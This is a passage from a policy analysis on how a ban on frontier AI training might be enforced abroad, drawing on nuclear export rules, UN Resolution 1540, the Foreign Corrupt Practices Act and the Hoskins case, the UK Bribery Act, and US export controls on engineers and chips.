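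The regulations exempt publicly available information and the results of fundamental research. This protects professors and journals, as the exclusion for publishing and teaching would in a training ban. The same exemption would leave a larger gap in AI, because developers and universities have published many of the methods.

A wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender intended to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Congress added civil fines in 2018, so the department can punish paperwork failures and careless transfers without a criminal trial.

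#### The prosecution of Szuhsiung Ho

In April 2016 a federal grand jury in Tennessee indicted Szuhsiung (Allen) Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalised American, along with the consulting firm he ran from Delaware and China General Nuclear Power, a large Chinese state-owned company. Ho had recruited American experts to help the company with a small reactor, fuel assemblies, instruments for reactor cores and computer codes. According to the indictment, the scheme began in 1997. The charges included conspiring to help produce special nuclear material abroad without authorisation, with intent to benefit China, and acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government.

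In January 2017 Ho pleaded guilty to the conspiracy, but without the allegation that could have brought a life sentence. This reduced the maximum to ten years. In August 2017 the court sentenced him to two years in prison, followed by a year of supervised release.

The case shows that an American court will punish someone for supplying know-how to a civilian project abroad. Prosecutors had to prove only that the work needed a licence and that Ho knowingly arranged it without one, not that China would use the help for weapons or that he had stolen a secret. A prosecutor in a training case would have a similar task, and could leave the legislature to argue about how dangerous the model was.

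The Ho case is weaker evidence about engineers who emigrate, because Ho and his recruits lived in the United States, where the FBI could question witnesses and collect records. One of the recruits, a manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, pleaded guilty before Ho was indicted. The Chinese company stayed beyond the court's reach. Prosecutors described the case as the first of its kind, although section 57b was then more than 60 years old. The licensing system has probably depended much less on prosecution than on companies that apply for permission because they have American business to lose.

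### How the Security Council bound states that had signed nothing

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 placed duties on every UN member, including those that had not joined the weapons treaties. The council could do this because all UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. It adopted the resolution in April 2004, after investigators exposed the private network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

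Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing, according to the United Nations guide. A committee monitors progress but cannot punish a state that does nothing. By March 2022, 185 states had sent it at least one report, according to its chair's statement to the United Nations Security Council. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022) reports that the council later extended the committee's mandate to November 2032.

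A similar resolution on AI would do more than any rule on nationals, because the host state would have to ban unlicensed training. The company in the training example would then be breaking local law, and the host's police could search the data centre. But any of the council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto the resolution. Some governments, including India's, complained in 2004 that the council was making laws for countries that had not agreed to them. They would probably object more strongly to limits on a valuable civilian industry.

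Copying Resolution 1540's definition of "non-state actor" would create another problem, because it covers only people and organisations that are not acting under the lawful authority of a state. A national AI laboratory would fall outside it, and a private developer licensed by its host state might too. An AI resolution would have to cover state projects expressly, which would make it harder to adopt.

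### How far the comparison with AI holds

Part 810 works partly because nuclear engineering depends on experience. People who have already built reactors can save a country years of mistakes it would make working from textbooks alone, and Ho's recruits sold that experience. Frontier training also relies on a small number of skilled people. If most of them are citizens of member states, requiring a licence for work abroad would let those states control a scarce input.

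Both industries also have few major suppliers. A small number of companies can build a complete power reactor, and even fewer can make the best AI chips or the machines that produce them. These companies have lawyers, government contracts and much to lose, so many would obey a licensing rule without being prosecuted. The comparison will weaken if better methods let smaller companies train dangerous models on fewer or older chips.

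The comparison between weapons and AI training is much weaker on public attitudes. Only four UN members have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and states first agreed to ban the use of poison gas in war decades before it. A government that sheltered a nerve-agent chemist would usually deny it, but it might boast about a new AI laboratory and offer the engineers citizenship. It would have little reason to hand over evidence or suspects, and the engineers might see nothing wrong with their work. Long prison sentences modelled on the weapons laws would then be harder to justify to foreign courts and to juries at home.

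A training ban would also have difficulty exempting civilian use. Under the American chemical weapons law, a toxic chemical is not a weapon if its owner intends a peaceful purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose, so a pesticide factory can operate without breaking that law. Supporters of a training ban fear that a developer with peaceful plans could lose control of a model, so a similar exemption would defeat the ban. The ban would have to cover even a company that wanted to cure cancer. Part 810 covers peaceful nuclear power, but most reputable applicants can expect to get a licence. A treaty that reserved frontier training to one developer would offer no licences to others.

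Nuclear regulation can also rely on physical measurements. International inspectors can weigh uranium and test its enrichment, and the United States can make its permission depend on those inspections. FLOP leave no comparable material behind, so officials must rely on chip counts, power use and the developer's records. A run at a fixed FLOP limit will also produce a more capable model every year as training methods improve, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous as it was in 1954. Congress has been able to leave section 57b largely unchanged for decades, but someone would need the power to lower a training ban's threshold.

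## What does the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act show about reaching companies?

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the US law against bribing foreign officials, holds American parent companies responsible for much of what their foreign subsidiaries do, without treating the subsidiaries as American. A training ban could copy most of its methods. But the Act benefits because almost every country already criminalizes bribery, whereas a non-member state would have chosen to allow frontier training.

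Congress passed the Act in 1977, after more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments. For the next twenty years, few other countries punished their own companies for bribing officials abroad.

### Whom the Act covers

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York, sets out the categories.

| Category | Who belongs to it | Where the ban applies |
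|---|---|---|
| Issuers | Companies of any nationality with securities registered in the United States, or that must file reports with its securities regulator | Anywhere |
| Domestic concerns | US citizens, nationals and residents, and businesses organised under US law or with their main place of business there | Anywhere |
| People acting for either | Officers, directors, employees, agents and shareholders acting on the company's behalf, whatever their nationality | Anywhere |
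| Everyone else | Other foreign people and companies | Only while they are in the United States |

Until 1998 the Act's ban on bribery applied to issuers and domestic concerns only if they used "interstate commerce" to further the bribe. A phone call or bank transfer between the United States and another country was enough, but an American in Lagos who paid a minister in cash from a Nigerian bank account might have escaped the ban. The 1998 amendment added a rule based on nationality alone. Under the U.S. Code, a "United States person" who does anything abroad to further a bribe now commits an offence whether or not interstate commerce is involved.

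The amendment defines a US person as a US national or an organisation formed under US law, a narrower category than "domestic concern". A permanent resident is a domestic concern but not a US person, as is a company registered in the Cayman Islands and run from California. Prosecutors must still show a link to commerce in both cases.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act's rule covering the Cayman company is worth copying into a training ban. The model clause set out earlier would miss a foreign-owned, foreign-registered developer whose managers and engineers all work in San Francisco. Extending the clause to companies with their main place of business in the United States would cover that developer.

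### How a parent becomes liable for its subsidiary

Congress left foreign subsidiaries out of the direct ban in 1977. The committee that settled the final text cited the "inherent jurisdictional, enforcement, and diplomatic difficulties" of including them. It expected to reach the same conduct in other ways. An American who bribes officials while working for a foreign subsidiary is liable, and so is a parent company that bribes officials through one. US sanctions on Iran and Cuba, by contrast, do bind foreign subsidiaries.

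The simplest of several ways prosecutors can connect a parent company to a subsidiary's bribe is to show that the parent took part. According to Mondaq's *Second Edition of the DOJ/SEC FCPA Resource Guide*, a critical commentary on the government's guidance, a parent is liable if it "authorized, directed, or controlled" the unlawful activity. In the training example, the board minutes approving the foreign run would probably be enough to show this.

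A parent is also liable if it pays a subsidiary or consultant knowing that some of the money will be used for a bribe. The Act counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, so executives can't protect themselves by not asking. A training ban needs a similar definition. Otherwise a parent could send its subsidiary $100 million for "computing services" and later claim it didn't know the money would fund a training run.

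The most disputed method is to treat the subsidiary as the parent's agent. Under the government's broadest version, the parent is liable even if it neither knew of the bribe nor approved it. Mondaq reports that a senior Justice Department official seemed to retreat from this position in 2019, but the DOJ and SEC's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2020) kept agency as a basis for parent liability. Courts have rarely tested the theory against a parent, because companies nearly always settle.

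The Act's accounting rules avoid much of this argument. Issuers must keep accurate books and adequate financial controls, including at subsidiaries they control. If a subsidiary records a bribe as a consulting fee, the parent's accounts are wrong too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, can bring a civil case without proving that anyone at headquarters knew about the bribe. Where the parent holds half the votes or less, it need only use its influence in good faith to get the subsidiary to keep adequate controls.

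A training law could require a parent company to keep a register of every large training run in its corporate group, listing the chips, FLOP and licence for each. An omission would be an offence by the parent in its home country, where it could easily be prosecuted, and a prosecutor could prove the offence without establishing who ordered the run. However, the FCPA's accounting rules apply only to issuers, and a training law would also have to cover privately owned developers.

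The largest settlements show that a US stock market listing can expose a company to heavy penalties. Goldman Sachs agreed in 2020 to pay over $2.9 billion, in a case that Global Relay's *Trump halts enforcement of FCPA, directs AG Bondi to revise guidance* counts among the law's landmarks. Goldman bankers had taken part in a scheme to pay about $1.6 billion in bribes, mainly to officials in Malaysia and Abu Dhabi, for business with a Malaysian state fund. The bank earned roughly $600 million in fees. The parent company was an issuer under the Act because its shares trade in New York. Its Malaysian subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

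The Act's maximum fine for a company that pays bribes is only $2 million per violation. Prosecutors can seek far more because a general federal statute allows fines of up to twice the gain from a crime. This limit would be hard to apply to a training run, since an unsold model has no obvious price. A fine based on a corporate group's worldwide turnover, as in the British superintelligence bill, would be easier to calculate.

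### *Hoskins* and the foreign executive

Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive in Paris, helped an American company arrange bribes, and the courts held that the FCPA did not cover him. He worked for the UK subsidiary of Alstom, a French power and transport group. The American company, another Alstom subsidiary, hired two consultants to bribe Indonesian officials to win a $118 million power plant contract. According to prosecutors, Hoskins helped choose the consultants and authorised their payments. He emailed and phoned colleagues in the United States but did not travel there during the scheme.

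A grand jury indicted Hoskins in 2013. Since he was neither American nor an employee of the American subsidiary, prosecutors argued that he was guilty as a conspirator and accomplice. This argument usually works, as when a getaway driver is convicted of bank robbery without having entered the bank.

In 2018 the Second Circuit rejected the argument that conspiracy law could extend the Act to foreigners abroad whom it does not otherwise cover. The Act deals with almost every combination of nationality, location and relationship to an American company, and the judges concluded that Congress had left out people like Hoskins, the defendant, on purpose. An early draft had relied on conspiracy law to reach individuals. The Carter administration wanted more clarity and protection for foreigners, and Congress replaced that approach with a list of the people covered. The court added that the presumption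 against extraterritoriality would have led to the same result, because the Act did not clearly extend conspiracy liability to foreigners abroad who were not on the list.

Prosecutors could still try to prove that the FCPA covered Hoskins as an agent of the American subsidiary. A jury convicted him in 2019 on eleven of twelve counts, seven of them under the FCPA. The trial judge then threw out those seven convictions for lack of evidence that he was an agent. In the second appeal, *United States v. Hoskins* (2022), the Second Circuit agreed by two votes to one. Managers at the American subsidiary had given Hoskins instructions and made the final decisions on consultants. But they had not hired him, could not fire him and had no say over his pay, and he had no power to sign contracts for their company. The majority concluded that Hoskins and the managers worked together as colleagues, and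 that the subsidiary did not have enough control over him to make him its agent.

Hoskins still received a 15-month sentence for money laundering. Those convictions stood because the bribe money had gone from Connecticut through an account in Maryland. Alstom, the French parent company, had pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to pay $772 million. Prosecutors could charge it under the Act's accounting rules because its shares had been listed in New York.

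Judge Gerard Lynch joined the 2018 decision in *United States of America v. Pierucci (Hoskins)* but thought the outcome made little sense as policy. He pointed out that the Act can punish a junior foreign employee who carries a bribe for an American company, but not a foreign executive who directs the company from above, and he suggested that Congress reconsider (Lynch, 2018). In 2019 a federal judge in Chicago declined to follow the ruling, so the point is not settled nationwide.

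The case exposes another weakness in the model clause, which would cover a foreign subsidiary that Americans control but not the subsidiary's foreign staff as individuals. After *Hoskins*, prosecutors could not safely rely on conspiracy law to fill that gap. The FCPA covers the officers, employees and agents of a covered company, whatever their nationality, when they act on its behalf. If the model clause did the same, a Portuguese engineer at the subsidiary would be liable as its employee, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the parent controlled her. Her own government might object, since her only link to the United States would be her employer's owners.

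A foreign parent company is harder to reach. Suppose a group based in a non-member state has an American laboratory that writes training code for an unlicensed run in that state. The foreign executives who order the code would be in Hoskins's position, outside the list of people the law covers. Congress could add them by making it an offence to direct or induce a US person to break the ban. That offence would have a strong territorial link to the United States, since the work they ordered took place there.

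### The convention that made the rule a shared one

Hoskins's own country could also have prosecuted him. As Lynch noted, Britain and France had both joined the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. According to Tarun's *The FCPA's Expansive Jurisdiction*, the convention dates from December 1997, and the US Senate approved it in July 1998. More than forty states now belong, but China and India are not among them.

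The bribery convention requires each party to make it a crime for anyone to bribe a foreign official, and to make companies liable as well as individuals. The requirement to cover companies goes beyond the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rule on conduct abroad covers only individuals. But the bribery convention is weaker on nationality, because a party must apply its law to its nationals abroad only if it already does so for other crimes, and on the same principles. A country that usually requires double criminality can therefore keep that condition, which weakens a bribery law much less than it would weaken a ban on AI training.

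American companies had pressed for an agreement because they believed the FCPA was losing them contracts. A Senate committee wrote in 1998 that they had "operated at a disadvantage" against competitors who could bribe without fear of punishment. Some governments subsidised bribery. Germany, for example, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income until 1999.

The evidence that American companies lost business because of the Act is mixed. John Graham, a business scholar, compared American exports to more and less corrupt countries in a 1984 study and found no sign that the Act had reduced the American share. *Forbidden Payment* (1995), by the economist James Hines, examined several measures, including foreign investment and aircraft exports, and found that American business activity fell in countries where bribery was common. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American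 companies without doing much to reduce bribery. Neither result is conclusive, because both studies had to separate the Act's effects from other changes after 1977, including those in oil prices and exchange rates.

Hines's finding is the more worrying one for a training ban. A government could accept some lost sales in exchange for a safer world, but it would gain little safety if foreign developers did the training instead. The slow spread of the bribery rule is also discouraging. Congress told the executive in 1988 to seek similar laws abroad, and the convention came nine years later. But the American law gave the United States a reason to keep pressing for them. A former official quoted in the International Bar Association's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* recalls that the American case in the 1990s was "all about commerce", because common rules would let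 everyone compete on equal terms. Companies already bound by a national training ban would have the same motive to lobby for a treaty.

### Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery

Britain has gone further than the United States in making companies responsible for people who work for them. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone "associated" with it pays a bribe to win it business or some other advantage. Anyone who performs services for the company counts as associated, and this can include a subsidiary. The prosecutor need not show that a director knew, or that the company controlled the person. The company's only defence is that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

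Section 7 of the UK Bribery Act applies to companies formed in the United Kingdom and to any foreign company that does part of its business there. The bribery can take place anywhere. The person who pays the bribe needs no connection with Britain, and prosecutors can pursue the company without first convicting that person.

A law modelled on section 7 could make a parent company guilty of failing to prevent training that would be unlawful if it took place in Britain. This would solve a problem in ControlAI's British bill, under which people in London might escape liability as accomplices because the subsidiary abroad had committed no offence. Parent companies would then have to set up controls in advance, such as a rule that no subsidiary may rent more than a certain number of chips without approval from headquarters.

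Section 7 requires an intention to benefit the company charged, and British government guidance states that a parent is not liable merely because a subsidiary later pays it a dividend. A training law would have to drop this condition, because a subsidiary could claim that it trained the model for its own business. The law should hold the parent responsible for subsidiaries it controls, whoever was meant to benefit.

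Prosecutors do use the offence, but not often. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Ultra Electronics, a British defence company, settled charges of failing to prevent bribery in Oman and Algeria. It was the first such agreement by Britain's Serious Fraud Office since 2021. In the same quarter the office lost a jury trial of individuals. Companies have more reason than individuals to settle, and a jury may find it easier to see that a company's controls were poor than that a particular manager was corrupt.

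### What happened when a president stopped enforcing the Act

On 10 February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the FCPA without changing the statute. His order, the White House's *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), described the Act as "stretched beyond proper bounds" and harmful to American foreign policy. According to Latham & Watkins' *DOJ Focuses FCPA Enforcement With New Guidelines* (2025), the order directed the attorney general to start no new cases without a specific exception, to review existing cases and to issue new guidelines.

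The Justice Department issued the guidelines on 9 June and lifted the pause the next day. The guidelines aim to limit "undue burdens" on American companies abroad and focus on conduct that directly harms US national interests, according to ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Issues New Guidelines for FCPA Investigation and Enforcement*. These aims fit poorly with Article 5 of the OECD convention, which forbids parties to let "considerations of national economic interest" influence bribery investigations. But the convention has no court to enforce it, and its parties instead review one another's records and publish criticism.

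FCPA enforcement fell steeply in 2025. The Justice Department brought seven actions that year, only two of them against companies, according to WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review*. That was the lowest total since the law firm began counting in 2010. The department's peak was 37 in 2019, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, although the two counts may use different methods. The SEC listed no FCPA cases for 2025, its first year without any since 1999, Jaeger reports in Compliance Week. The Justice Department's FCPA section reportedly shrank from 35 people to 10, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration's Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025). Rebuilding that expertise could take years.

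Enforcement of the law has partly recovered. Miller & Chevalier (2026) found in August that prosecutions were below historical levels but the Justice Department was still bringing meaningful cases. In July the agricultural company Scoular agreed to pay $10 million over bribes to Mexican border officials, according to Law360's *Scoular Agrees To $10M Deal Resolving Mexico Bribe Case*. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a jury convicted a former investment banker in August over a power plant in Ghana, and that two other men pleaded guilty in October. However, Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reported in July that the department was trying to drop some prominent older prosecutions, and that the SEC had brought no new FCPA cases that year.

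A pause in enforcement would damage a training ban more than it damaged the FCPA. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring an FCPA case, so a later administration can still punish a bribe paid in March 2025. Many companies kept their anti-bribery controls for that reason. But the pause lasted four months, long enough to complete a frontier training run. A later prosecution could punish the company only after the model already existed. A president who thought the ban was helping China would also have a more persuasive argument for suspending it than Trump had for pausing FCPA enforcement.

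Other governments have given way to similar pressure. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems after Saudi Arabia threatened to end security cooperation. American prosecutors pursued BAE anyway, and in 2010 it paid a $400 million fine, partly for false statements about its anti-bribery programme. A treaty on frontier training could make it more likely that one country prosecutes when another backs down, if each member's law covered any developer doing business on its territory, as section 7 does. The ban would then depend less on any single government, but there would be more disputes about who should prosecute.

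Congress could also let licensed developers sue competitors that train without a licence. The FCPA gives private companies no such right. Under *RJR Nabisco*, a developer would probably have to show a loss in the United States, such as losing customers to the unlicensed model, unless the licensing statute expressly covered injuries abroad. A president could not suspend these suits by ordering prosecutors to stop.

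### Bribery is a crime in the host state

The FCPA prohibits bribery that the host country's own law usually prohibits too. It provides a defence for payments that are lawful under the written law of the official's country, but this rarely succeeds because hardly any country has a written law that permits bribing its officials. In a training ban, the same defence would excuse almost everyone in a non-member state, so the model clause rules it out.

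The difference also affects whether the host country will help. In 2013 the Justice Department announced charges against Jald Jensen, a sales manager at an American aircraft-maintenance company, over bribes in Latin America. He remained at large until May 2026, when Interpol and Panama's border service found and arrested him, according to Morrison Foerster. He was in American custody by September and pleaded guilty in October. It took 13 years to bring him to court, even for a crime that both countries recognise. A government that had invited an AI developer to train there would be much less willing to help.

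Evidence at the parent's headquarters is easier to obtain because investigators can demand its emails, budgets and chip contracts without the host state's help. The parent also usually has too much business at home to ignore these demands. Goldman Sachs could not realistically have left New York to avoid its fine. A young AI company with a few hundred engineers, rented chips and foreign investors might be able to leave, and it would have reason to do so before its first unlicensed training run.

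## What do export controls on US persons show about reaching engineers?

US export law forbids Americans to do some work abroad, even when no American product is involved. But it covers AI training only if the engineer knows that the model will serve weapons programmes or military intelligence, so it does not cover most frontier training. The best evidence of how engineers and their employers react to such a law comes from the Commerce Department's October 2022 restrictions on Americans' work for advanced chip factories in China.

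### From goods to people

Export controls usually apply to items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information to certain places. If an American repairs a German machine in a Chinese factory using only German parts and manuals, no American item has crossed a border, so a law about American items would usually not apply.

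Congress filled part of this gap in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The section in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* requires the president to control "the activities of United States persons, wherever located" if they relate to any of six subjects:

- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons
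- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services

Courts look for a clear sign that a statute applies abroad, and the words "wherever located" provide one. For the first five subjects, the next section of the U.S. Code requires Americans to get a licence for supporting work even if US export controls would not otherwise cover the items involved.

Frontier training is not on the list. Congress could add it as a seventh subject in a line or two, and BIS already has the licensing staff and penalties to administer the control. But an amendment that short would let officials set the FLOP threshold and the exemptions, and change them without a vote in Congress.

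The controls on US persons have grown in stages. They had long covered weapons work when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) extended them to foreign military intelligence, which the Export Compliance Training Institute describes as a first. Congress added other military and security services to the statute in December 2022. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed using this wider authority to restrict work for ordinary military customers. The regulations in force in August 2026 did not include that change.

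### What counts as "support"

The main export rule on people, 15 CFR 744.6, forbids US persons to "support" the weapons work it lists or military intelligence without a licence from BIS. The ban on supporting chemical and biological weapons applies everywhere, while the ban on supporting military intelligence applies to China, Russia and a handful of other countries.

According to Arnold & Porter (2022), US persons are citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, companies formed under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone who is in the United States. A Portuguese engineer is therefore covered while she works in San Francisco but not after she flies home, unless she is a permanent resident, who is covered anywhere. The definition does not mention separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, so the subsidiary in the training example would not be a US person, though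 its American engineers would be.

The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* defines support to include shipping or transferring foreign items that a person knows will go to a banned use, and "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist that use. An ordinary job can therefore be an offence, and the government does not have to show that the engineer passed on a secret or handled a controlled product. A training ban could adopt this wording almost unchanged.

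The knowledge requirement protects people who have no reason to suspect a connection with weapons. As under the FCPA, it does not protect someone who avoids finding out, because awareness of a high probability of such a connection counts as knowledge, according to the law firm Steptoe. BIS can also notify a person or an industry that a particular activity needs a licence. After that notice, an engineer can't claim that she saw no connection with weapons.

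### The October 2022 rule on chip factories

BIS used this power to restrict American work at advanced chip factories in China. Only Congress could add chipmaking to the statute's list, so BIS informed all US persons that certain work for these factories "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction and therefore needed a licence. It reasoned that advanced chips go into the supercomputers that weapons designers use.

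The rule applied to factories that made chips meeting certain technical thresholds. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022) lists these as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and working memory at 18 nanometres or below. The thresholds seemed designed to catch particular companies, including Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of flash memory.

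A US citizen or permanent resident at such a factory could no longer do three things without a licence, even if everything involved was foreign:

1. authorise the delivery of equipment, materials or technology for making the chips
2. carry out the delivery
3. install, maintain or repair the equipment

An American engineer at YMTC could not legally repair a Japanese etching machine, and an American vice-president could not approve its purchase and delivery. An American who designed memory cells and did not deal with supplies or machines could probably keep working. She still faced some legal risk, because "items" in export law include technology, and explaining a production method to a colleague might count as transferring it.

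HSF Kramer (2022) reported that the licence requirement could apply even if an American did not know that the work was for a covered factory, so ignorance was less of a defence than usual. The current rule keeps a version of this for some chipmaking equipment and technology. An American needs a licence if she knows that a Chinese factory makes chips but can't tell whether they are advanced.

The restriction on US persons took effect on 12 October 2022, five days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed it, which is faster than a legislature could hope to act. BIS might try the same method with frontier training, by issuing a notice that any training run above 10^26 FLOP could help someone design a biological weapon. The ban on supporting biological weapons covers every country, so the notice could too. But the statute refers to "specific" weapons, and a court might find the link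 to a general-purpose model too weak. A later administration could also quickly withdraw the notice.

### How companies and staff reacted

Employers acted before most of their American staff had to decide anything. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, told American employees to stop serving customers in China. Pan, Cao and Qu, citing a source familiar with ASML's memo, report that the instruction also covered green card holders. They also report that Lam Research, an American equipment maker, was pulling its American engineers out of operations in China. Fortune (2022) relayed a report that Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, had told its American employees to stop research work at once. YMTC asked Americans in core technical posts to leave, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TelecomLead's *China's YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*.

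Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the people who left. The most specific figure is for people at risk, the more than 40 Americans the Wall Street Journal found in senior posts at Chinese chip companies. RANE (2022), a risk consultancy, thought the rule might force them to resign or, in extreme cases, give up their citizenship. An assessment in Semiconductor Digest described "mass withdrawals" of American workers from YMTC and several other companies. The China Project disputed the claim that every American in the Chinese chip industry had to resign, and TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* later reported that some could stay.

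Bloomberg (2022) reported that shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, also fell 9.3 per cent in three days. The fall is weak evidence of the effect of the rule on people, because the United States restricted chips and chipmaking equipment in the same package.

The most encouraging evidence for a training ban is that two Chinese companies, YMTC and Naura, took Americans off the work themselves, even though the rule on US persons did not bind the companies. They depended on foreign suppliers and had reason to avoid further trouble with Washington. A foreign AI laboratory that needed more American chips might do the same. A state laboratory that already had enough chips would have less reason to, and might instead offer its American engineers citizenship and legal help.

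### The exemption for employees of allied companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security later narrowed the rule according to who employs the American. The revised rules took effect on 17 November 2023, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023). The chip restrictions no longer apply to an individual who works for a company headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country, unless a company from China or another arms-embargoed country owns most of that employer.

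Americans who service machines in China for ASML, or who work at a South Korean company's factory there, are now exempt from the chip restrictions. Section 744.6 still forbids them to support weapons work or military intelligence without a licence. Americans who do the same servicing work for YMTC still need a licence. Under the eCFR text, freelancers are exempt while they work for the allied company and covered while they work for the Chinese one.

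The exemption makes sense if the allied government can control its own companies. By late 2023 the Netherlands and Japan had both restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, so an American rule for ASML's engineers would have duplicated Dutch law and annoyed the Dutch government. Members of an agreement on AI training could exempt each other's companies in the same way. The agreement would have to ensure that each member enforced the ban, or a developer could move its headquarters to the most lenient member and take its American staff along.

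### The 2025 guidance on AI training

In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said for the first time how the rule on US persons might apply to AI training. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warns that a US person may need a licence for any work that may assist the training of AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This applies only where there is knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Without that condition, the warning would cover an American who tuned a shopping assistant for Alibaba.

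The statement is guidance, so it created no new offence, but such documents put exporters on notice, which makes it harder for them to deny knowledge later, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). BIS also threatened to add foreign companies that train such models to its Entity List, even if they have broken no US rule. Being listed restricts a company's access to American products.

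A test based on purpose suits a missile guidance system better than a general-purpose model. The engineers who train a general-purpose model often don't know who will use it. They probably have the required knowledge if their employer has a contract with a military intelligence agency, but probably not if it only might sign one next year. The test would also miss a developer who had peaceful plans but lost control of a model, leaving the same gap as the chemical weapons law's exemption for peaceful uses.

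### Rules on model weights and rented chips

Since the start of 2025, BIS has regulated two other parts of AI development, neither of which involves engineers' work. The first was the export of model weights, the numbers that training produces. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, according to Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The department formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

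The November 2026 rule regulates data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 BIS had treated cloud computing as outside the export rules. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia chips could therefore rent them in another country. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) says the new rule closes this loophole, and notes that Megaspeed is suspected of having sold such access from Singapore.

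BIS did this by controlling the chips. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, they could complete about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

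The same rule favours American companies that build abroad. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. If the host state in the training example were Malaysia, the American company's subsidiary might be able to import its chips without a licence as long as the exporter reported the sale. For unlicensed training runs, a ban would have to reverse that preference.

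### How much work abroad is already covered?

These rules leave an American free to help train most models abroad. The table applies section 744.6 to some typical cases.

| What an American does abroad | Does she need a licence under section 744.6? |
|---|---|
| Trains a commercial model for a laboratory in the Gulf | No |
| Trains a chatbot for a Chinese company, with no sign of military use | Probably not |
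| Trains a model that plans supplies for the Chinese army | Probably not, though the State Department's arms rules may apply |
| Trains a model for a Chinese company, aware that military intelligence will very probably use it | Yes, and BIS would normally refuse |
| Trains a model in any country, knowing that it will help to make biological weapons | Yes, and BIS must refuse if her contribution is material |

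The size of the run makes no difference in any of these cases. An American could lead a 10^27 FLOP run in the Gulf without a licence under this section, but would need one to work on a small model that helped Chinese military intelligence sort photographs. Other laws may still apply. US sanctions, for example, would bar most work for an Iranian laboratory, and an engineer would need to check the ordinary export rules before sending American software or technical data abroad. S. 321 would cover nearly all AI work for Chinese organisations, but Congress has not passed it.

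### Controlling chips or controlling people

An export control on chips can reach foreigners, which gives it a big advantage over a control on American engineers. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad is subject to US export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if a factory made it with equipment that is. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips on machines that rely on American technology, so those chips are still subject to US law when they are sold from Taiwan to a buyer in Brazil, and when that buyer resells them.

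BIS wrote a version of the rule for advanced computing in October 2022, alongside the restrictions on people. According to Gibson Dunn, the records companies then had to keep included a supply-chain certificate, which helps later buyers know that a chip is covered. The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster.

BIS designed its chipmaking restrictions on people to complement its controls on items, so they apply only to items that are not already subject to US export law. If a machine contains enough American technology, anyone who sends it to a Chinese factory may need a licence. If it doesn't, the licence requirement applies only to the Americans involved. Without the rule on people, a Chinese factory could have bought wholly foreign equipment and hired Americans to run it.

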